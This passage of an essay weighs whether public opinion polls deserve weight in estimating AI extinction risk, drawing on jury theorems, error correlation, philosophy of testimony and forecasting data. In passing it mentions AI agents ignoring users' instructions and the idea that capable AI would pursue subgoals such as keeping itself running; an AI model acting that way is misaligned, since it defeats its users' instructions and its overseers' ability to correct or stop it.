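The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it applies to a majority vote between two alternatives and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In its simplest form, each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct alternative, and whether one voter is right does not affect the chance that another is. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

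If 1,001 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is right about 26% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes this effect, can't be used to determine whether voters are right more or less than half the time.

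Treating poll respondents as independent sources of evidence gives absurd results. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity, about 106 more people than didn't. If each of them were independently right 51% of the time, every "likely" would multiply the odds of extinction by 0.51/0.49 and every "unlikely" would divide them by the same amount. The whole poll would have a likelihood ratio of about 70, enough to raise an analyst's estimate from 5% to 79%. In The Argument's poll, 27% of 3,008 voters thought extinction likely. If everyone else counts as a vote against, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1 to 10²⁴ in the other direction. The questions differed, but no difference in wording could justify treating extinction as probable after one poll and all but impossible after the other. The error is in treating respondents as independent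 when they follow the same news.

Even with independent voters, the theorem would suit this subject badly. People who put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 5% or 40% should all answer "no" if they have to say whether it will happen. A unanimous "no" is therefore compatible with any probability below 50%, and most of the dispute about AI is over which of those probabilities is right.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a voter to be right about extinction 51% of the time, because that is a success rate over many questions and extinction can happen only once. A pollster could instead ask whether the probability of extinction is above 10%, but nobody could check the answers afterwards, because humanity could survive whether the probability was 1% or 30%.

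Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in the working paper *Jury Theorems*, raise a more general problem: the theorem's two assumptions tend to conflict. People usually become competent by learning from good evidence, but much of that evidence is the same for everyone, so when it is misleading, they all make the same mistake.

### Averages

Averaging suits probabilities better than voting does, because it uses the numbers that people give. It also has an exact mathematical property that people often cite in favour of including a wide range of opinions. Let *T* be the true value, *x* any one person's estimate and *m* the mean of all the estimates. Each person's error can be split in two:

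x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears, because the deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Because the variance of the estimates can't be negative, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, and it is smaller whenever the estimates differ. This holds for any group and any question, even if the members are not competent or independent.

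But the result compares a group's average estimate only with the estimates of its own members, so it doesn't show that the average is more accurate than the best member, or that a bigger group is more accurate than a smaller one. Suppose two experts estimate a risk at 2% and 6%, and the right figure is 3%. Their mean is 4%, an error of one percentage point. Three lay respondents then join the group and answer 1%, 15% and 50%. The group is now far more diverse, with the variance of the estimates rising from 4 to about 334, but the average squared error rises more, from 5 to about 473. The mean is now 14.8%, an error of 11.8 points.

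If the right figure were 10%, adding the same three people would have helped, because the experts' mean would be off by 6 points and the combined mean by only 4.8. Adding them makes the average more accurate if the right figure is above 9.4%, halfway between 4% and 14.8%, and less accurate if it is below that. So we can't tell whether to add them unless we already have a fair idea of the right figure.

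One could avoid referring to a "right" probability by scoring forecasts against the outcome, with *T* equal to 1 if humanity goes extinct and 0 if it doesn't. The identity still holds. But respondents who raise the mean would then make it more accurate if extinction occurs and less accurate otherwise, which doesn't help anyone decide now whether to include them.

### Shared errors

Averaging reduces error most when people's mistakes are unrelated, so that one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Suppose each person's error has the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the mean of *n* estimates is then:

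σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. The variance of the mean therefore can't fall below *r* times the variance of a single person's estimate, however many people answer. This is because each person's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part and a personal part, and averaging shrinks only the personal part.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent people who would do equally well.

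| Correlation between errors | 1,000 respondents are worth | 1,000,000 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults has a margin of error of about three points, because the pollster chose them independently of one another. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that they are all wrong about AI for the same reason.

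Nobody has measured *r* for answers about extinction, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Everyone in a poll reads the same question in the same format, so they share any error the format causes.

Many poll respondents also see the same news stories, which creates a problem when we consider the poll alongside expert estimates. Suppose the probability that leading researchers will issue a warning about extinction is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Their warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. The public knows nothing about the danger except what the researchers say. The chance that a poll will find most people worried is 0.4 if the researchers have warned them and 0.1 if they haven't, whether or not the danger is real.

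Suppose researchers have a 0.6 chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. Suppose also that a poll has a 0.4 chance of finding a worried majority after a warning and a 0.1 chance without one, whether or not the danger is real. For someone who has seen only the poll, a worried majority is evidence of danger, because its chance is 0.28 if the danger is real (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 0.16 if it isn't (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1), a ratio of 1.75. For someone who already knows about the warning, the chance is 0.4 either way, so the poll adds no evidence. An analyst who starts at 5% should go to about 14% on hearing the warning, which is 3 times as likely if the danger is real, and stay there on seeing the poll. An analyst who multiplies the two ratios, 3 and 1.75, will end up at about 22% by counting the researchers' warning twice.

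Combining an expert's estimate of the risk with poll answers from people who have just read about similar warnings gives those warnings extra weight. Something close to this could easily have happened in September 2026, when the press reported Evan Hubinger's estimate and most Americans said they had followed news of the AI companies' calls for slower development.

### Followers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the general form of this argument. He asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it matters how many others are on each side. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because they agree with him about everything, each follower is exactly as reliable as he is, yet a thousand of them add nothing to the case for his opinion. Similarly, people who repeat a rumour add nothing to the case for it.

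Goldman wrote this partly against a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which anyone who does better than a random device deserves some positive weight. In that model, each new follower would pull a listener further towards the guru. Goldman shows why this is wrong by splitting up the likelihood ratio for two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H:

ratio for X and Y together = ratio for X alone × P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

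A blind follower of X believes H whenever X does, whether H is true or false, so the last fraction is 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 for someone who accepts only 40% of what X says but is equally likely to accept X's true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false.

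This can happen in two ways. Y may reach the belief independently of X, like a second eyewitness to a crime. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed, and agree after finding none. In both cases, Y might have caught a mistake if X had made one.

John Pollock objected that, without evidence of a connection, a listener may presume that two experts' opinions are independent and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman answered that people working in the same field very often take their views from the same third parties, so independence is a poor assumption. His answer applies at least as strongly to public opinion on AI, since most people can only have learned about extinction risk from somebody else. Goldman also thinks creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

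In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady rejects Goldman's principle that followers who aren't independent add nothing. According to Alves and Posselt's overview of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady's reason is that followers have usually chosen whom to follow. If many sensible people rely on a particular weather forecaster, we have more reason to trust that forecaster, because people who can't predict the weather well may still be good at judging who can.

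A person who knows nothing about weather can still provide evidence about it by trusting a particular forecaster. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right 50% of the time. If she predicts rain, and rain was otherwise as likely as not, its probability is now 70%. Suppose we then learn that a neighbour who knows nothing about weather trusts her, and that this neighbour trusts 80% of good forecasters but only 40% of useless ones. The probability of rain rises to about 77%. If a second such neighbour has independently chosen to trust her, it rises to 82%. More neighbours can't raise it above 90%, because their trust is evidence only about whether she is good, and even good forecasters are right only 90% of the time.

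Coady is right that followers can matter, but his case doesn't refute Goldman's formula. Good forecasters have more followers, so the neighbour is a little more likely to agree with the forecaster when she is right than when she is wrong, which makes the fraction larger than 1. The case does show that a person can satisfy Goldman's condition while knowing nothing about the subject, which matters a good deal for lay opinion.

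In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further and argued that no account of "dependence" makes the usual principle true. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks the answer, or first makes sure that Beth is good at logic, his agreement counts as evidence even though he got the answer from her. Lackey calls this kind of dependence *autonomous*. If he copies blindly, his agreement doesn't count as evidence, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, which means he was never Beth's equal as a source.

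Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people use one method to tell the sex of a chicken, and one woman, Dawn, uses another. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and Dawn says "female", the chicken is equally likely to be either, because the millions' answers count as only one use of one method. This is true even if those people have never heard of one another. Barnett argues that the weight of their agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it in advance, and that a second person's opinion adds no evidence when the first person's makes it certain.

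This also explains Lackey's examples. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes. His agreement isn't certain beforehand, and when he does agree, the probability that she is right rises from 83% to 91%. If everyone already knows that Chad trusts Beth and copies her without checking, his answer adds nothing, though his trust in her may add something.

Under Barnett's test, disagreement among poll respondents doesn't show that they are independent. In another of his examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, when he writes the opposite. His answers are somewhat unpredictable and right more often than not, but his answer adds no information once Beth's is known, because the only new thing in it is the roll of the die. Similarly, a poll in which some people repeat an expert's warning and others reject it because of their mood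 or the order of the questions would show a wide spread of opinion but contain no information beyond the warning.

### Widespread belief

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether the fact that a belief is very common is evidence that it is true, mostly in the case of belief in God. Thomas Kelly's *Consensus Gentium* (2011) considers the modest view that widespread belief in God is some evidence that God exists. Kelly reaches no verdict about God, but his account applies to other beliefs too. On his account, widespread belief in a claim supports it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why so many people believe it.

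If ten people separately work out a sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that the answer is 138. Even the best mathematician of the ten should usually conclude that she made the mistake if the other nine agree on a different answer. But if nine of them copied from the tenth, the copying explains the agreement and the number of people no longer matters. Agreement can fail to be evidence even when the people who agree are reasonable. Kelly imagines framing a butler so skilfully that everyone has good grounds to think him guilty. The person who framed him should give their agreement no weight.

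For AI, Kelly's condition means that the danger itself must help to explain the poll results. Kelly points out that a plausible rival explanation can weaken an argument from common belief even before anyone has shown it to be true. The AI polls have several rival explanations, and some are supported by evidence, including the loose use of "likely" and some respondents' readiness to worry about almost any catastrophe a pollster names. There is also much less consensus to explain. Kelly is writing about a belief held by well over 60% of the world's population, whereas the share of Americans worried about AI and extinction ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the question.

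Loren Meierding applies Bayes' theorem to the argument about God and expects better worldwide polling to show that it is sound. Better polling would count believers more accurately, but the strength of the argument depends on why they believe, which a count doesn't measure.

Kelly allows that the number of people who hold a view can matter, and his reply to John Stuart Mill favours listening to people who know less. Mill wrote that other people's opinions should only prompt a thinker to examine their reasons. Kelly answers that thinkers make mistakes, so even someone who has seen all the evidence learns something from how others have judged it.

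He also gives the example of an urn of black and white marbles, from which one person sees ten draws and another sees six. The first person is better informed but should still move towards the second's estimate, because the six draws are additional evidence. If the first saw seven black marbles and the second saw two, their best joint estimate is that 9 in 16 marbles, or 56%, are black. If ten people with six draws each report, the first person's ten draws are only a seventh of the total.

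The urn example shows why crowds of non-experts can beat an expert, and why they might not when estimating AI extinction risk. Each person in the example has seen some marbles. If a thousand more people joined who had seen none and had only heard the first person's estimate, the group would still have only ten draws to go on.

Kelly also uses the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where contestants did much better by asking the studio audience than by phoning the friend they thought most likely to know. Audience members answered without consulting one another, and those who didn't know the answer did little harm because guesses tend to spread across the options. If ten people in a hundred know the answer and the other ninety guess evenly among four options, the right answer gets about 32 votes and each wrong one about 22.

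Errors in guesses about a small probability don't cancel like this. If the right figure is 1%, a guess can be at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high, so no single low guess can offset a "50%" from someone who has no idea.

Kelly answers the charge of copying partly by noting that religious belief lasts. People may take it from their parents, but each could later give it up, and most don't. Concern about AI has also lasted, if less steadily. But persistence is evidence only when people have tested the belief in some way, and, as Kelly says of religion, much depends on how reflectively they hold it. He also considers the possibility that some people who sincerely profess a belief don't fully hold it, since they act much like those who reject it. That may be true of the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely but gave AI little political priority.

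### What would make lay answers informative

Lay respondents can contribute most clearly through private experience, which gives them evidence of their own. Workers know how their employers use AI, and people who use AI agents every day see them ignore instructions in settings that no laboratory has tested. Researchers could learn something new about how often systems misbehave from a thousand such users' reports. But getting from those reports to a probability of extinction takes several more steps, and a respondent who has to reduce the experience to that one number will lose most of it. A pollster who wants to learn about the experience would do better to ask about it directly.

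Lay answers could also help if the public's errors differed from the experts', since experts can share a bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Many of the people who estimate AI risk work for AI companies, and others chose the field because they were already worried, while the public has fewer such ties.

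The value of adding another opinion to an estimate depends on how large the errors are as well as how correlated they are. Suppose the experts' aggregate is typically off by 5 percentage points and the public's by 20, and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weighted average gives the public about 6% of the weight and lowers the typical error from 5 points to about 4.9. An equal split raises it to about 10. If the correlation is above 0.25, as it might be if the public gets its views from the experts, any positive weight on the public makes the estimate worse.

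Jack Wright's *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) shows that statistical independence alone doesn't make a group more reliable. Wright finds that a proof that agreement among more independent experts is better evidence depends on assuming that more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. If they are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result is reversed. Wright thinks independence helps when people bring different relevant skills and knowledge, because they can then find faults that others would miss. A layperson who had noticed a flaw in an argument about AI would be useful in this way, but in a discussion rather than a poll, which would record only their estimate of the risk.

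That leaves Coady's suggestion that people may be good judges of whom to trust. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, uses the example of climate change to argue that laypeople can judge which scientists are trustworthy and whether those scientists agree. AI extinction risk is harder to judge this way because specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after four months of discussion in the XPT. With no consensus to recognise, the public would have to judge which side is more reliable.

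The little evidence about how people decide whom to believe isn't encouraging. The split between liberals and conservatives in Engagious's message tests suggests that political loyalty affects their choice. That loyalty would be much the same whether the warnings were true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Pollsters could test people's judgment more directly by asking respondents which forecasters they trust on AI, then checking whether those forecasters have been more accurate than the others on questions that now have answers.

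## How accurate lay and expert risk judgements have been

No forecaster has a record on human extinction, so evidence about accuracy has to come from related questions whose answers can be checked. Studies of known dangers, such as causes of death, test whether people can tell rare events from common ones. Short-range forecasts test whether they can assign sensible probabilities to future events, and forecasts of AI progress test whether they understand where the technology is going. Poor results on these questions leave little reason to trust someone's answer to the harder question of extinction, though good results don't guarantee that the answer is right.

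### Known dangers

In the classic study of known dangers, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge how often people die from 41 causes. Participants picked the more common of two causes in one task and estimated the number of deaths from each cause in another.

People had a rough sense of which causes of death were more common. When comparing two causes, they were generally poor at picking the more common one only when it killed less than twice as many people as the other. But they made some bad mistakes. Students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

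People's estimates were too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. People also thought some causes were much more frequent than others that killed just as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that the second error arose partly because people hear more about some deaths and remember them better. Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* disputes the usual reading that people exaggerate dramatic dangers such as homicide.

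Random error alone may explain the first bias. Someone who has no idea whether a disease kills ten people a year or 10,000 will tend to guess somewhere in between, which is too high for a rare disease and too low for a common one. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) review research on probability judgements in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* and note that random error can account for much, though not all, of the inaccuracy psychologists have found.

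We can't conclude from this bias that the public also overestimates extinction risk, because that would assume the true risk is small, which is the question at issue. The bias raises estimates of small probabilities and lowers estimates of large ones, so to correct for it we need to know the probability at which it switches from raising estimates to lowering them. Suppose people's answers always fall halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the true probability and some middle value. If the middle value is 10%, an answer of 2% comes from a true probability of 0.4%. If the middle value is 1%, the same answer comes from a true probability of 4%. Researchers can find the middle value for causes of death from statistics, but there are no statistics for extinction.

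### Whether experts judge risks better

The 1978 study had no expert group. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the nine studies that did compare experts with lay people and found little empirical evidence that experts judge risks more accurately. Wright and colleagues restate the review and explain why the evidence was so limited.

Eight of the nine studies compared experts' risk ratings with the public's but didn't check either against the facts. In these studies, toxicologists, nuclear scientists and other specialists usually rated risks differently from the public, and mostly lower. The belief that experts are more accurate came from the remaining study, which Paul Slovic and two colleagues published in 1985. They asked experts and three lay groups to rate 30 hazards by the risk of dying from them. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with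 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups.

That result is not decisive, because there were only 15 experts, and it is unlikely that any of them was an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans alike. The lay groups may also have understood the question differently. The researchers asked about "risk", which the experts apparently took to mean something like deaths per year. Lay people may also have considered whether a danger is voluntary or controllable, and nobody had told them that the researchers would compare their answers with death rates.

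Rowe and Wright found in their review that hardly anyone had checked whether lay people judge risks as accurately as experts, so the review doesn't show that they do. Wright and colleagues then ran a fairer test in 2002, in which life insurance underwriters and students estimated how likely people were to die of various causes. Both groups ranked the causes roughly correctly but overestimated how likely the deaths were. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did significantly better only when judging how many times more deadly one cause was than another, and even then both groups underestimated the differences.

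Wright and colleagues explain this with what they call *learnability*. Experts become good at judging probabilities when they get prompt and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. An underwriter may wait 20 years to find out that a decision was wrong, and firms train junior underwriters to agree with senior ones. Practice alone isn't enough, because people also have to pay attention to the results. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found that they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people.

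Judging the risk of extinction from AI is about as hard to learn as any task can be. Wright and colleagues expect expert judgement in such cases to be about as poor as lay judgement, and they say the most an analyst can do is make sure a person's probabilities are consistent with one another. This is of limited use. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust an answer, but in Wright and colleagues' own experiments, people with more consistent probabilities were no more accurate.

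Underwriters and students, however, were both estimating how often existing causes of death occur. An estimate of AI risk also depends on what the technology will be able to do and how people will use it, and forecasters do get feedback on those questions.

### Short-range forecasts

The best direct comparison of the public with skilled forecasters comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a continuing test of how well AI systems predict events. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Each spent about an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from 200, which gave an average of 49 answers per question. The researchers also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and could discuss the questions with one another for about half that time.

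The researchers gave each group's median forecast on every question a *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The results below cover forecasts from one week to six months ahead.

| | Questions generated from data series | Questions from forecasting sites and markets | Overall |
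|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best language model at the time | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The public did quite well. Its median forecast removed 52% of the error that comes from always answering 50%, compared with 62% for the superforecasters' median, and was closer to the outcome than theirs on 22% of the questions. Some of the gap may come from effort, since the superforecasters had much longer to work. However, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the scores, the half of the questions that came from forecasting sites and markets included a recent crowd forecast, which the public could copy. The gap was more than twice as large on the other questions.

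Language models have since overtaken the public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median ranked second on the first leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The leaderboard still used the original forecasts, so the fall doesn't mean the public had become less accurate. Its rank must be lower still by now. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters, whose forecasts also date from 2024. On 11 August, by Dominus's count, the top system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. These scores use a newer scale, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as running from 0 to 100, with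 50 for an uninformed guess.

These results are weak evidence of how well anyone judges very small probabilities, because the Brier score barely penalises errors in them. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who says 0.01% will do worse on average than one who says 1%, but only by about 0.0001 per question. The gap between the public and the superforecasters was 0.025, which is 250 times as large. A forecaster could therefore underestimate every rare disaster by a factor of a hundred and still rank near the top.

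### The tournament's first results

The XPT asked short-range questions as well as questions on extinction, so it can be used to check whether people who forecast the near future accurately tended to hold a particular view of extinction risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The organisers scored specialists, superforecasters and a sample of the educated public on those 38, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

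Specialists answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Participants from the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

The public did much worse here than in ForecastBench. One likely reason is that ForecastBench scored the median of many answers. Taking the median also improved accuracy in the XPT, by about one standard deviation among the tournament's own participants. These participants had also spent months on the subject, with rewards for accuracy. So the median forecast of fifty members of the public can be respectable even though a typical member forecasts poorly.

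The specialists and superforecasters also did poorly. As individuals, they were less accurate than a rule that predicts no change and a rule that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Predicting no change also means predicting that humanity won't go extinct, a forecast that would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

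The organisers found no relation between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants gave neither consistently higher nor lower estimates of extinction than the least accurate quarter. The scores therefore can't settle the dispute between the specialists and the superforecasters. Accuracy is still relevant to whether public opinion should count, because nearly everyone in the tournament was much more accurate than the public sample.

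Karger and colleagues' article on the tournament may explain the missing relation. They report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and they suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result will embarrass them. If so, short-range questions test people at their most careful, and they may be less careful about extinction, whether they are worried about AI or sure that there is no danger.

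### Forecasts of AI progress

The XPT participants expected much slower AI progress than there was, though the specialists were less wrong than the superforecasters. Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance. Three were about test scores, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

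The public tends to expect slower progress than experts or superforecasters do. The LEAP panel started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In its first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts also expected self-driving cars to make 20% of rideshare trips by then, compared with the public's 12%. These figures may make the general public look better informed than it is, because most of the lay group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The organisers weighted the group's answers to match the US population, but weighting by age or education doesn't adjust for how engaged people were.

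The eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) repeated a question from the first, which asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. It also gives figures for the public.

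| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest software task AI will complete by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI will complete eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

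The task lengths are from tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs, and the forecasts were about the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away, and only slightly below the medians of the other two groups.

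The superforecasters' estimate of AI's impact rose by 0.39 points in nine months, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Nobody will know until 2040 whose estimate of the impact was right, but the superforecasters badly underestimated AI in the XPT and have since revised their views considerably. The public has hardly changed its view despite the same advances in AI.

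We can't tell from the public's errors about AI progress whether its estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low. People who underestimate what AI will be able to do may also underestimate how dangerous it could be, but the public is also more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects, which should raise its risk estimates. In the same survey wave, 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 72.7% of experts.

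The public sometimes agrees with the experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected annual American growth of 2.5%. The groups differed far more over policy. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

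After readers objected, the institute also corrected one of LEAP's early results. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each one best matched reality. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Although its staff specialize in forecasting, they had mistaken a share of people for a probability, as headline writers also do. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it will both answer "30%", so the answer isn't that person's probability for the scenario. The institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

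### If the experts are weak too

It is largely true that experts, like the public, have no track record of predicting extinction, and that many of them have money or reputations at stake. Some people conclude that the public deserves more weight, but these are only reasons to trust experts less and don't make lay judgements more trustworthy.

In the early 1990s, British politicians used expert predictions to reassure a frightened public that beef was safe to eat despite "mad cow disease". The predictions turned out to be poor, which was a good reason to stop relying on them, but the public's fear was still not an estimate of how many people would die.

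The argument looks stronger than it is because the weights in an average have to add up to one, so any weight taken from the experts goes to whoever else is in the average. In the earlier example, with typical errors of 5 points for the experts and 20 for the public, the public's best weight was about 6%. If we learn that the experts' typical error is 10 points, that weight rises to 20%, and to that extent the argument is right. But the public is no more accurate than before, and the combined estimate now has a typical error of about 9 points instead of 5.

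If both groups turn out to be twice as inaccurate as we thought, even this small gain disappears and the public's best weight stays at 6%. The lack of a record on extinction likewise applies to both groups, so it is no reason to give the public more weight. Where there is a record, as in the XPT, the public's is worse.

Specialists have no advantage on some subjects. In one forecasting tournament, teams of social scientists predicted American trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction over the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. This result supports counting public opinion better than any general complaint about experts does, because it measures how well the public did. The subject probably helped the public, though, because ordinary people know something about how satisfied people are with their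 lives, and such trends change slowly.

Conflicts of interest affect some experts more than others. An employee of an AI company may play down the danger to avoid regulation or play it up to make the product sound powerful, while a safety researcher's funding may depend on people being worried. The obvious remedy is to ask experts without those ties. LEAP allows a rough check of whether this would matter, because its panel includes academics and policy researchers as well as industry staff. In its first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The forecasts were about AI progress rather than extinction, and only 20 of the panelists worked for the five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate bias. Still, there is no sign so far that leaving out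 industry staff would change expert forecasts much.

Many AI researchers don't know the arguments they would need to assess to judge extinction risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, and much of the case for extinction risk depends on it. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.

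The experts who knew these ideas were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting that statement was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Participants' views also barely changed after they read short passages about AI, including arguments for taking the danger seriously. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. About one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

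*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a different pattern among 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University. Beforehand, those who knew the arguments gave about the same probabilities as those who didn't. Afterwards, the average estimate was six percentage points higher. Those who had known least raised their estimates most, and ended up with higher estimates than the better informed. People who go to such events are hardly typical, but the result is a reason not to treat lay estimates as settled, since a single event can raise them by several points.

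Field's survey weakens the case for treating someone as an authority on extinction just because they research AI. A researcher can be excellent at training neural networks without ever having thought about what a much more capable system would do. But the survey doesn't support giving weight to public opinion, since most of the public have surely not heard of instrumental convergence either. If knowing the arguments matters, the weight should go to people who know them, whether or not they build AI.

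Specialists in AI risk are a small, self-selected group and may share unquestioned assumptions, which outsiders can check. In the XPT, superforecasters from outside climate science made closer forecasts than climate specialists on two climate technology questions. The specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

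Specialists in AI and in climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than outsiders did. This made the specialists less wrong than the outsiders about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage on AI came from understanding it and how much from general optimism about their own fields. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

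These outsiders were good forecasters who spent months reading and disputing the specialists' reasons. To get a similar check from the public, researchers would have to give people the arguments and enough time to examine them, then record their objections as well as their estimates.

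## What a democratic right to a say covers

The *democratic ground* for counting an opinion is that its holder has a right to a say, however accurate the opinion is. Everyone would die if AI caused human extinction, so everyone seems to have such a right, and it may look like a short step from there to including everyone in the estimate of the risk. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

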